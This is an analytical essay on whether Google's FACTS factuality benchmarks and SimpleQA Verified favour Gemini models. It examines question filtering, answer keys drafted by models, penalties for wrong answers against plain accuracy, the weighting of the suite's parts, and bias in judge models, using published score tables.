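Before seeing the result, a reader should think there is a 50% chance that a given test is tilted. Authors lead 120 tests, of which 80 are tilted, so a win raises that chance to 67%. They lose 80 tests, of which 20 are tilted, so a loss lowers it to 25%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answers:

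- chance of a tilt after a win = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67
- chance of a tilt after a loss = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

Even after a win, there is a one-in-three chance that the test is fair. That figure depends heavily on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who thought only 10% of such tests were tilted would raise that estimate to 18% after a win. A win is also weaker evidence of a tilt when the author's model is unusually strong. If the model would lead 70% of fair tests and 90% of tilted ones, a win raises the chance of a tilt from 50% to only 56%.

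Google's three launch wins on factuality tests aren't independent evidence of a tilt. If they were, and each win doubled the odds of a tilt as in the original example, they would raise the chance from 50% to 89%. But the FACTS suite shares its Grounding prompts with the earlier test and, like SimpleQA Verified, tests recall. If Gemini models are good at remembering facts, that strength would help Google on both the suite and SimpleQA Verified.

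### What changes when developers choose which results to publish

The calculation so far assumes that developers publish every test they write. Suppose instead that a developer writes three tests and publishes one. Either all three are fair or all three are tilted, with an even chance of each. The chances of winning each test are the same as before, and the three results are independent.

A developer that wants to publish a win will usually have one, because it wins at least one of the three tests 78% of the time if they are fair (1 − 0.6³) and 99% of the time if they are tilted (1 − 0.2³). When developers choose which result to publish, a published win raises the chance of a tilt from 50% to only 56%, compared with 67% when they publish everything.

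This means a developer can get a flattering leaderboard by choosing which test to release, without biasing any of them. It doesn't make the published win more trustworthy, because an outsider could inspect the published test, find nothing wrong with it, and still get a misleading impression of how the developer's model compares with its rivals.

Selective publication can also weaken the evidence from a loss. A developer might want to publish a loss to look impartial or to draw attention to a problem that no model has solved. With three tests to choose from, it would have at least one loss to publish 94% of the time if the tests were fair and 49% of the time if they were tilted. A published loss would then lower the chance of a tilt only to 34% instead of 25%.

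The chance of a tilt depends heavily on the developer's motive. If the developer hoped to win and published a loss only because it had lost all three tests, that chance would fall to about 4%. Humanity's First Exam is hard to judge because outsiders don't know whether Google expected a Gemini model to win it, or how many other tests Google wrote and never released.

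## Whether the choice of questions favours the author's model

A benchmark's author can influence the ranking by choosing which questions to include. Most authors want hard questions, so they run existing models on a large pool and drop the questions those models answer correctly, a method called adversarial filtering. This usually disadvantages the models used for filtering, but using a model in other ways to build a test can favour it.

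### How a filter changes a ranking

Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, with 40 in common. To shorten the set, A's maker could keep all 60 questions that A gets right and 20 of the rest, 10 that only B gets right and 10 that neither does. Or it could drop every question that A gets right.

| Who answers correctly | All questions | Keep A's 60 and half the rest | Drop A's 60 |
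|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Only A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Only B | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Neither | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| **A's score** | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| **B's score** | 60% | 62.5% | 50% |

The two models are equally good, but A wins by 12.5 points under the first rule and loses by 50 under the second. No developer would openly adopt the first rule, but something close to it can happen by accident if a developer has its model draft the reference answers and discards the questions the model finds no answer to.

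The second rule penalises the specific model that did the filtering. By launch day the developer often has a newer version, which may avoid the penalty. Every remaining question is one that the old A got wrong, so the new A's score depends only on how many of those it now gets right. Say the new version correctly answers 75 of the original 100 questions. If the old version missed 25 of those 75, the new one scores 62.5% on the filtered set and beats B. If the old version missed only 18 of them, the new one scores 45% and loses to B, despite scoring 15 points higher than B on the full set.

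A new version therefore inherits more of the penalty if its mistakes closely resemble the old version's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points in a set of 349 models and by 2.2 points in a set of 71. Two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. This evidence is indirect, because models can miss the same questions while giving different wrong answers. It suggests that a new version inherits some of its predecessor's weaknesses, but fewer if the developer has rebuilt the model than if it has only adjusted it.

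Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn. When a model was tested on questions filtered with its own base model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter, especially when the filter was strong. These were small models trained to pick from a few options, and the filter and the tested model shared a base model, so they were probably more alike than GPT-4 and GPT-5 are.

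Recent studies have found less disruption, though they tested different things. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) varied how strictly a filter selected questions, and the ranking barely changed. It didn't vary which models did the filtering, which matters more here. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept a harmful question only if models from at least two of five families refused it. Refusing was the safe response, so this rule might have helped those five families. They did score higher as a group, but the paper attributes this to the strength of the Claude and GPT models among them. That is plausible, but test developers tend to pick strong models as filters, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

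### How OpenAI chose the original questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA. Workers whom OpenAI calls AI trainers wrote each question and its answer, with a link to a supporting web page. They then looked at four responses from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. All four responses came from versions of GPT-4 until near the end, when OpenAI replaced one of those versions with GPT-3.5, which let in slightly easier questions.

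This is a mild filter, since a question could stay even if three of the four responses were right. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. ChatGPT compared the answers, checked the questions against OpenAI's rules and corrected their grammar. OpenAI's models therefore influenced which questions were selected and how they were worded, but people supplied the answers.

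The filter should have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models relative to Anthropic's. Wei and colleagues looked at Claude's scores to check that they hadn't written a test that was hard only for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, so the test was hard for Claude too. But this doesn't show how much the filter lowered GPT-4o's score, because nobody has published scores on the questions that the trainers rejected. The net effect was probably a slight disadvantage for OpenAI, though o1-preview still came first.

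### How Google cut 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues made SimpleQA Verified by putting OpenAI's questions through nine further steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as filters. The table shows which steps used models or company data.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 | Models or data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's full set | 4,326 | 55.1 | GPT-4 models |
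| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 | The three filter models |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 | Gemini Embeddings, the three filter models |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 | Leading models, not named |
| Remove sites that restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 | Controls for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 | The three filter models |
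| Resolve conflicting sources (non-numeric) | 1,117 | 56.1 | Models with search, not named |
| Resolve conflicting sources (numeric) | 1,073 | 56.5 | Models with search, not named |
| Widen numeric answers into ranges | 1,073 | 58.4 | – |
| Keep the hardest 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.6 | The three filter models |

Much of the cutting removed repetitive questions, such as the 119 in OpenAI's set about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. When several questions shared a source page, Google's researchers preferred one that all three filter models had answered incorrectly. At the end they dropped 73 questions that all three had answered correctly. The filter models came from three companies, including Google, so this filtering put Google's own model at a disadvantage as well as the other two. *ArenaBencher* (2025), a method for making benchmarks harder with feedback from several models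 at once, reports that the resulting tests were fair across systems.

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to train on its pages. Google's version of this control is called Google-Extended. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because their sources used such controls for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Removing questions from a site that blocked only Google would help Gemini, which was less likely to have learned the answers, and removing those from a site that blocked only OpenAI would help GPT-5 for the same reason. The paper doesn't break down the 809 by company.

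Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 54.4 to 55.0 at this step. That implies it scored about 53 on the questions Google removed and 55 on those it kept, a difference that could easily be chance. Haas and colleagues tracked only Gemini 2.5 Pro from step to step, so we can't tell whether its rivals gained more or less at this one.

Tracking one model also adds to the risk of unintentionally favouring it, because the researchers had to choose several cut-offs, such as how similar two questions could be before one was removed. When they corrected the answers, Gemini gained most from resolving conflicts over non-numeric answers (2.1 points), then from accepting approximate numbers (1.9 points). Rivals probably gained from both changes too, but the table doesn't show whether they did.

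Haas and colleagues published how the scores of all 13 models differed between the full set and the final 1,000 questions, which is a better test of the outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.5 points, while GPT-5 gained 1.8, o3 gained 1.9 and o4-mini gained 2.9. The largest drops were for GPT-4o (3.5), Claude Opus 4 (4.0) and Claude Sonnet 4 (4.4). On average, OpenAI's seven models gained 0.6 points and Google's three lost 0.4. Only the changes for o4-mini, GPT-4o and the two Claude models are statistically significant, and the rest are small enough to be chance.

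Some of this looks like the penalty in the worked example. GPT-4o was one of the filters, and it lost ground, while its successors GPT-5 and o3 did not. The two Claude 4 models also lost ground, perhaps because they share more gaps with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the new balance of topics could also have hurt them. Whatever the cause, the selection if anything slightly helped OpenAI's newer models against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It hurt Anthropic's models, but they were too far behind for this to affect first place.

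### Why hard questions often have wrong answers

A filter that keeps the questions models fail will keep hard questions and also questions with a wrong answer in the key, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026), at Meta, measured how much keeping only the questions that models get wrong raises the share of wrong labels. The study used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could apply any filter and count the wrong labels among the images left. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The share was 28% among images that one standard classifier got wrong, 41% among those that four models all got wrong, and 61% among those that 66 models all got wrong. In ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark built with this kind of filter, correcting the labels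 moved models in the top ten by up to two places.

These percentages come from photographs and shouldn't be applied to short questions about history or sport. But Humanity's Last Exam used the same kind of filter on text questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) cites an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

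OpenAI estimated a much lower error rate for SimpleQA. It had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, then read through the disagreements by hand and found that about 2.8% of the questions had real problems. One was about the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car was there in both 2014 and 2015.

Google removed far more. When Haas and colleagues looked for conflicting sources, they discarded 145 of the 1,218 questions they had left, or 12%. The two figures measure different things, since sources can conflict over a correct answer. Google had also spent several steps favouring questions that all three filter models failed, which would have concentrated OpenAI's mistakes before anyone looked for them. (The sample question about Lilongwe is not one of the mistakes that remain. It asks for the city's longitude, not its latitude, and 33.7738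 is correct.)

Errors in the answer key favour a model when they match that model's own mistakes, which is most likely if the model wrote the key. Suppose instead that 10% of the key is wrong and no model reproduces the wrong answers. Models that would have scored 60% and 50% on a perfect key then score 54% and 45%, and the lead shrinks from ten points to nine.

### FACTS Parametric: Gemini drafts the answers

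Gemini drafted the answer key for FACTS Parametric, as Cheng and colleagues describe. Several published questions read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown". The paper doesn't say where the questions came from, but if it was Google Search, Google may have trained Gemini on similar queries.

The researchers kept a question only if Gemini 2.5 Pro's search results included a Wikipedia page that supported its draft answer. Next, five open-weight models tried the questions without search, and the researchers dropped any question that at least one of them answered correctly, judged against Gemini's draft. Finally, the three outside annotators could propose corrections, each reviewed by another annotator, and the researchers discarded any question for which the annotators found no supporting Wikipedia page.

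Using five open-weight models keeps the filter neutral only if no commercial model resembles them much more than the others do. The paper doesn't name the five. Google and OpenAI both release open-weight models, so the filter could have included one closely related to either company's commercial models.

The drafting step is more of a concern than the filter. Requiring Gemini to find a supported answer resembles the rule that keeps questions A answers, but it is much weaker because a model with search can answer nearly all questions of this kind. Gemini's mistakes could also get into the answer key. For example, if Gemini drafts the wrong year for an album and an open-weight model gives the right one, the filter counts the open-weight model as wrong, so the question looks hard and stays in. If the annotators miss the error, any Gemini model that repeats it gets a point, while a rival that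 gives the right year doesn't.

The annotators saw Gemini's answer before they judged it, which may have made them more likely to accept it. Still, they were told to search beyond the page they were given, and having people check what a filter selects does seem to help. ImageNet-A is another set of photographs that models got wrong, but people reviewed the images afterwards. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

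For undetected errors in the answer key to explain Gemini 3 Pro's 20.6-point lead over GPT-5 on Parametric, about 10% of the key, or more than 200 answers, would have to be wrong on questions where Gemini gave the same wrong answer and GPT-5 gave the right one. Each such error shifts the gap by two questions, because it gives Gemini a point it should have lost and takes one from GPT-5.

SimpleQA Verified offers a rough check, because people wrote its original answers. If drafting the key gave Gemini a large advantage, Gemini models should do noticeably better on Parametric than on SimpleQA Verified, compared with their rivals. Eight models took both tests. The table shows their accuracy in percent:

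| Model | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 51.5 | +11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 63.2 | +7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 20.3 | +7.8 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 57.0 | +5.4 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 55.7 | +4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 30.6 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 16.0 | −1.3 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 20.4 | −2.6 |

Google's models did not consistently gain more than the others. GPT-4.1 improved most, Claude Sonnet 4 improved as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less than GPT-5. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 grew from 4.4 points to 7.5, so a bias of a few points towards Google is possible. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the key, since the two tests also differ in topics and judges.

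Parametric is the only one of the four tests where the choice of questions and answers probably favours Google's models. The advantage is likely to be a few points at most, so Gemini 3 Pro would still be well ahead without it.

### FACTS Search: filtered against Gemini

Google built the Search questions in four different ways, and Gemini was involved in most of them:

| Subset | Questions | How Google made them | Filter specific to the subset |
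|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote them | Gemini 1.5 had to fail, even with search |
| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | From Wikipedia, with clues from Google's Knowledge Graph | None |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini wrote them from several Wikipedia articles | Gemini had to fail with search |
| KG Hops | 356 | From the Knowledge Graph | None |

After the human checks, Google dropped every question, in any subset, that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. It named no other company's model as a filter. The filtering should work against Gemini, because Gemini 2.5 Flash needed search for every remaining question, while GPT-5 might still be able to answer some from memory.

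The results fit this. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last of the 15 models on Search and Gemini 2.5 Pro came 13th, although they ranked eighth and second on the FACTS suite as a whole. But they may have ranked low because they were poor at using a search tool. Gemini 3 Pro came first on Search, so any penalty had little effect on it.

Google DeepMind had used its own models this way before. For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) made a set of reasoning tasks harder until two Gemini models each scored below 70%. The best reasoning model they tested then scored only 44.8% across the tasks, on an average that gives extra weight to the worst results. Tasks made harder for Gemini can thus be hard for models in general, but this doesn't show that they are equally hard for every company's models.

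The 268 questions that Gemini wrote could instead favour Gemini. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models generate machine translation tests and grade the results. Each model ranked itself first. Part of this bias came from the test material, because each model wrote in its own style even when the researchers asked for variety. The rest came from models grading their own work, so the full effect doesn't apply to question-writing alone.

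Other studies of tests written by models suggest a smaller or less consistent effect. *BenchBench* (2026) found that models' advantages on tests from their own family were measurable but typically modest. *Silencer* (2025) compared each model's score with those of a group of reference models and found that some models did worse on model-written tests than expected. Gemini wrote only a seventh of the test's questions, so even a 10-point advantage on them would raise Gemini 3 Pro's Search score by just 1.4 points, less than its 6.1-point lead over GPT-5.

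The Knowledge Graph is harder to assess. This Google database of people, places and things and the links between them contributed to 1,288 of the 1,884 questions. To make a Two-Hop question, Google took a simple question and replaced the name in it with a description from the database, so "John Lennon" might become "Yoko Ono's spouse". KG Hops questions chain several links together. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, which is *Grave of the Vampire*.

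If Google trained Gemini on this database, Gemini might find such chains easier to follow. The scores that Cheng and colleagues report show little sign of this. The Gemini models available when they wrote the Two-Hop questions scored 30% on them without search and 38% with it. All the models used the same Brave search tool, so Gemini got no help from Google's search engine.

The choice of Search questions probably worked against the older Gemini models. The effect on Gemini 3 Pro could be anything from a small penalty to a small advantage. Scores for each subset would narrow this range by showing whether Gemini 3 Pro's lead is larger on the Knowledge Graph questions than on those included only if Gemini failed them with search. Cheng and colleagues report only one Search score per model.

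## Whether the scoring rule decides who comes first

A benchmark's author chooses the questions and also decides how much to penalize wrong answers. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet both answered about 20% of the questions correctly. But o4-mini got 69% wrong, while Claude got 35% wrong and declined the other 45%. Google ranks models by accuracy, which puts the two level. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones would put Claude 34 points ahead.

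### Some models guess much more than others

A model may decline often because it knows little or because its developer trained it to be cautious. To separate the two, we can set aside the questions a model got right and see how often it declined the rest instead of answering incorrectly. In the Parametric results from Cheng and colleagues, Google's three models declined only 5% to 7% of these questions. Anthropic's four declined between 20% and 57%, and xAI's two declined 17% and 19%.

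OpenAI's models ranged from 4% for o3 to 80% for GPT-5 mini, so one company's models can follow different policies. In 2024, OpenAI noticed that its o1 models left more SimpleQA questions unanswered than its GPT-4o models did. It suggested the o1 models' extra reasoning may have helped them identify questions they couldn't answer.

Rewarding guesses therefore helps Google's models against Anthropic's, and penalizing them does the reverse. The published results are detailed enough to check whether the choice of rule changes who comes first.

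### FACTS Parametric with a penalty for wrong answers

The simplest penalty subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. A declined question counts as zero. For two of the models, this gives:

- Gemini 3 Pro: 76.4 − 22.2 = +54.2
- GPT-5 mini: 16.0 − 16.4 = −0.4

The table applies the same rule to all 15 models. Wrong answers are all those not counted as correct or declined, including the very few responses that the judge couldn't resolve.

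| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct minus wrong | Rank by accuracy | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 1.4 | +54.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 34.9 | 1.9 | +28.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 58.5 | 33.6 | 7.9 | +24.9 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 13.3 | +24.7 | 5 | 4 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 1.9 | +15.9 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 44.7 | 3.8 | +6.8 | 6 | 6 |
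| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.6 | −0.4 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 11.3 | −2.3 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 | 36.9 | 29.9 | −3.7 | 8 | 9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 39.8 | 31.3 | −10.9 | 11 | 10 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3 | 34.6 | 45.1 | −14.3 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 55.5 | 14.0 | −25.0 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 64.3 | 5.1 | −33.7 | 9 | 13 |
| o4-mini | 20.4 | 69.1 | 10.5 | −48.7 | 12 | 14 |
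| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7 | 69.9 | 14.4 | −54.2 | 15 | 15 |

GPT-5 mini climbs seven places and Gemini 2.5 Flash drops four, but Gemini 3 Pro stays well ahead of everyone.

A harsher penalty wouldn't change that. Suppose each wrong answer costs L points. Only GPT-5 mini gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, so no other model could catch up as L rises. GPT-5 mini would move ahead when

16.0 − 16.4L > 76.4 − 22.2L, which means L > 10.4.

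By then both scores would be far below zero. A model that declined every question would score zero and so beat Gemini 3 Pro at any penalty above 3.4 points.

Gemini 3 Pro's first place on Parametric doesn't depend on its readiness to guess. If GPT-5 had correctly answered every question it declined, it would have scored 69.0%, which is still too low for first place. The other models would also have fallen short, except GPT-5 mini, which would have needed to get 89% of its declined questions right to win.

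### Search and Multimodal are closer

On FACTS Search, the scoring rule can change the winner. Gemini 3 Pro is first by accuracy but fourth by attempted accuracy, behind three Claude models.

| Model | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 87.6 | 11.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 85.5 | 13.2 | 64.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2 | 88.2 | 9.9 | 63.3 |
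| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8 | 89.7 | 8.0 | 61.8 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 65.0 | 88.9 | 8.1 | 56.9 |

But attempted accuracy ignores declined questions. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer instead, Gemini 3 Pro is still first. Claude 4.5 Sonnet overtakes it when the penalty reaches about 3.7 points. (With the 74.5% accuracy from the main FACTS table and the same attempted accuracy, about three points would be enough.)

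Whether a 3.7-point penalty is too harsh depends on what the answers are for. If a wrong answer loses L points and a model has a probability p of being right, a guess gains p points on average and loses L × (1 − p). Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 79% for a penalty of 3.7. Someone who would rather get no answer than one with less than a 79% chance of being right has a reason to prefer Claude 4.5 Sonnet on these results. Most people asking about films or sport would probably accept a lower chance.

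FACTS Multimodal does not count declined questions, but it has a similar trade-off between saying more and making fewer mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 scored highest on avoiding contradictions, at about 65%, compared with 58.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two Gemini models scored highest on covering the essential facts, at about 68%, compared with 59.9% for GPT-5.

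Google's accuracy measure requires a response to pass both checks. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 finish in that order, less than three points apart. A plain average of the two checks keeps the three in that order, but GPT-5 comes first if avoiding contradictions gets more than about 57% of the weight. Google also set the cut-off for how many essential facts a response must cover at half, and the paper doesn't report the ranking under a stricter one.

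### Telling every model to guess

An evaluator can also remove differences in how readily models decline to answer by asking all of them to guess. Epoch AI began doing this in its own runs of SimpleQA Verified on 27 August 2026. Before then, when it asked the question alone, Claude 4.5 Haiku declined 82% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 64%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%.

Generality Labs recommended the change and helped develop the wording. The new instruction describes the exercise as "a guessing game, not a test" and says that wrong answers carry no penalty. Epoch AI chose it after testing nine candidate instructions, as well as the question with no instruction, on all 1,000 questions with 12 models. The average abstention rate among the models it then re-evaluated fell from 15% to under 1%.

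A few sentences in the prompt were enough to get models that often abstained to answer, so much of the difference in abstention came from defaults that prompting could change. Removing that difference makes sense for Epoch AI because it uses these scores in an index of general capability that draws on 59 benchmarks, and a model shouldn't look less capable just because it tends to abstain rather than guess.

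Epoch AI retired the old scores and didn't set them beside the new ones, so its page doesn't show how far each model moved. A similar experiment gives some idea. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put OpenAI's full set of SimpleQA questions to four models, first on their own and then with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. These are the results in percentage points:

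| Scoring rule | What the model was told | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Nothing | 71 | 49 | 49 | 37 |
| Accuracy | Only correct answers count | 71 | 50 | 49 | 46 |
| Correct minus wrong | Nothing | 43 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Correct minus wrong | The penalty | 46 | 18 | 22 | 14 |

Claude 4.5 Opus gained nine points in accuracy when it was told that wrong guesses carried no penalty, while the other models gained at most one. The figures imply that it had declined to answer about a third of the questions when they were asked without that information. If its other answers stayed the same, it could correctly answer at least a quarter of the questions it had declined.

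Gemini 3 Pro comes first in every row. On the bare questions it had both the most correct answers and the fewest wrong ones (28%, against 30% for Claude), so no penalty for wrong answers would have moved it out of first place. The order of the other three models changes from row to row. Claude is last on accuracy, second with a penalty it isn't told about, and last again when all the models are told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and caution that this wasn't a controlled comparison of the models.

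They also tested two smaller OpenAI models, and telling these models to make their best guess changed which one won. Without that instruction, o4-mini beat GPT-5 mini by 20.6% correct to 16.0%. With it, GPT-5 mini won by 21.8% to 20.2%. But GPT-5 mini's wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% of all questions, and only about one in ten of its extra answers was correct, so it had been right to decline most of those questions. An instruction to guess gives a better measure of what a model knows, but it hides whether the model can tell when it doesn't know.

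### Should a wrong answer cost points?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at OpenAI, makes the best-known case for penalties for wrong answers. It compares two imaginary models. Model A admits when it is unsure and never makes anything up. Model B is otherwise similar but guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B gets a higher accuracy score because some of its guesses are right. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

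Developers also use such scores to decide how to train their models and which versions to release. If they aim for accuracy, they will tend to select models that guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for false statements can't outweigh many prominent tests that reward guessing, so they want to change how the prominent tests are scored.

Their later paper looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that one gives very little. Wei and colleagues, who designed SimpleQA, instead thought an ideal model would answer as many questions as it could and skip those it was unsure about. Yet developers often quote SimpleQA accuracy alone, and Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

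The 2026 experiment shows that making a model more careful can lower its accuracy. The researchers had each model answer each question twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. On the bare questions, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. Many users would welcome that trade, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would show the ten-point drop and not the reduction in wrong answers.

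OpenAI also stood to gain from a penalty for wrong answers in 2025. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem with scoring on accuracy alone by comparing two of the company's own models. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% to 22%), but it answered 75% of the questions wrongly, compared with 26% for the newer model. Similarly, on FACTS Parametric, GPT-5 trails o3 by 1.3 points on accuracy but leads it by 8.8 points with the penalty. The penalty also cuts Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 from 7.5 points to 3.6.

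A penalty for wrong answers could also have helped Anthropic's cautious models, and it could have hurt Google's the most. Still, it wouldn't have put OpenAI ahead on SimpleQA Verified that September. The accuracy and F1 scores that Haas and colleagues report imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each got about 44% of the questions wrong. Subtracting those percentages from the accuracy scores leaves Gemini's lead of about 4.4 points almost unchanged.

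The company that benefits from a penalty for wrong answers can also change within a year. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 2026 knowledge test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the main index, which penalises wrong answers.

Plain accuracy is easy to interpret, though. To set a penalty, someone has to decide how bad a mistake is, and there is no single right figure, as Kalai and colleagues accept. For example, making up a meaning for an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. An author who can choose any penalty can also choose one that suits its own model.

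A hidden penalty is also unfair to a model that would have behaved differently if told the rule, so Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the penalty. They admit that this makes the test less like everyday use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be before answering. If the penalty is zero, their method amounts to asking for a best guess, which is essentially what Epoch AI does.

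The two sides therefore disagree less about method than about what to measure. Accuracy with an instruction to guess is the better measure of knowledge, while a penalty for wrong answers is better for judging whether to rely on a model's answers. If a benchmark's author publishes the percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers, readers can apply whatever penalty fits their needs. Google published enough for this on Parametric and Search, which makes its choice of accuracy as the headline score much less worrying.

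### Do the equal weights favour Google?

The FACTS Score weights its parts equally, which helps Gemini 3 Pro because much of its lead comes from Parametric, but other weightings don't help its rivals much. Weighting each part by its number of questions gives Gemini 3 Pro 70.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.6 and GPT-5 62.3, which leaves their order unchanged.

No choice of weights would put another company's model first. GPT-5 is the only outside model that beat Gemini 3 Pro on any part, by 0.6 points on Grounding. For GPT-5 to pass Gemini 3 Pro overall, Grounding would need more than three quarters of the total weight. But with that much weight on Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro would come first, because it scored 74.2 on that part and GPT-5 scored 69.6.

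Second place is much less secure. GPT-5 would replace Gemini 2.5 Pro there if Search counted for slightly more than 26% of the total and the other three parts shared the rest equally.

GPT-5 can come first only if the scoring rules change as well. Suppose Parametric and Search used attempted accuracy, Multimodal counted only whether a response avoided contradictions, and Grounding stayed as it is. These rules favour careful models about as strongly as the published figures allow. With equal weights, Gemini 3 Pro would score 72.9 and GPT-5 71.0, so Gemini's lead would shrink from seven points to less than two. GPT-5 would come first if Parametric's share of the total also fell from 25% to below about 13% and the other three parts split the rest equally.

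## Whether automated judges favour models from their own maker

Every scoring rule starts from counts of correct and wrong answers, and those counts come from a judge model. Cheng and colleagues name the judges for every part of FACTS except Multimodal:

| Test | Judge | What the judge checks the response against |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-4.1 | A reference answer |
| FACTS Parametric | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A reference answer |
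| FACTS Search | Gemini 2.0 Flash | A reference answer |
| FACTS Multimodal | Not named | A list of facts and the image |
| FACTS Grounding, 2024 version | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The document in the prompt |
| FACTS Grounding, current version | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | The document in the prompt |

Gemini 3 Pro won two parts, Parametric and Search, and Gemini models are the only judges on both. It came fourth on Grounding, where GPT-5 does half the judging. Parametric and Search have short answers, which give a biased judge the least room to favour a model, so this pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it looks.

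### Grading a short answer and a long one

To grade a short answer, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's response. One Parametric question asks for the hometown of the musician Kevin Abstract, and the reference answer is Corpus Christi, Texas. The judge only has to check whether the response names that city, which requires no knowledge of Abstract. A well-written response that names Houston is still wrong.

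Some cases are still unclear. To find them, Haas and colleagues had a judge grade each response ten times, on a setting that makes its output more random, and then read the responses whose grades varied most. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer was 200, and the response was three a minute, or 180 an hour. Another response said that the series *Severance* never states how long a character worked in his department, although the reference answer was seven years. A judge could grade this response as a wrong answer or a refusal. Google widened the numeric answers into ranges and clarified its instructions on hedging, and both changes leave a judge less discretion.

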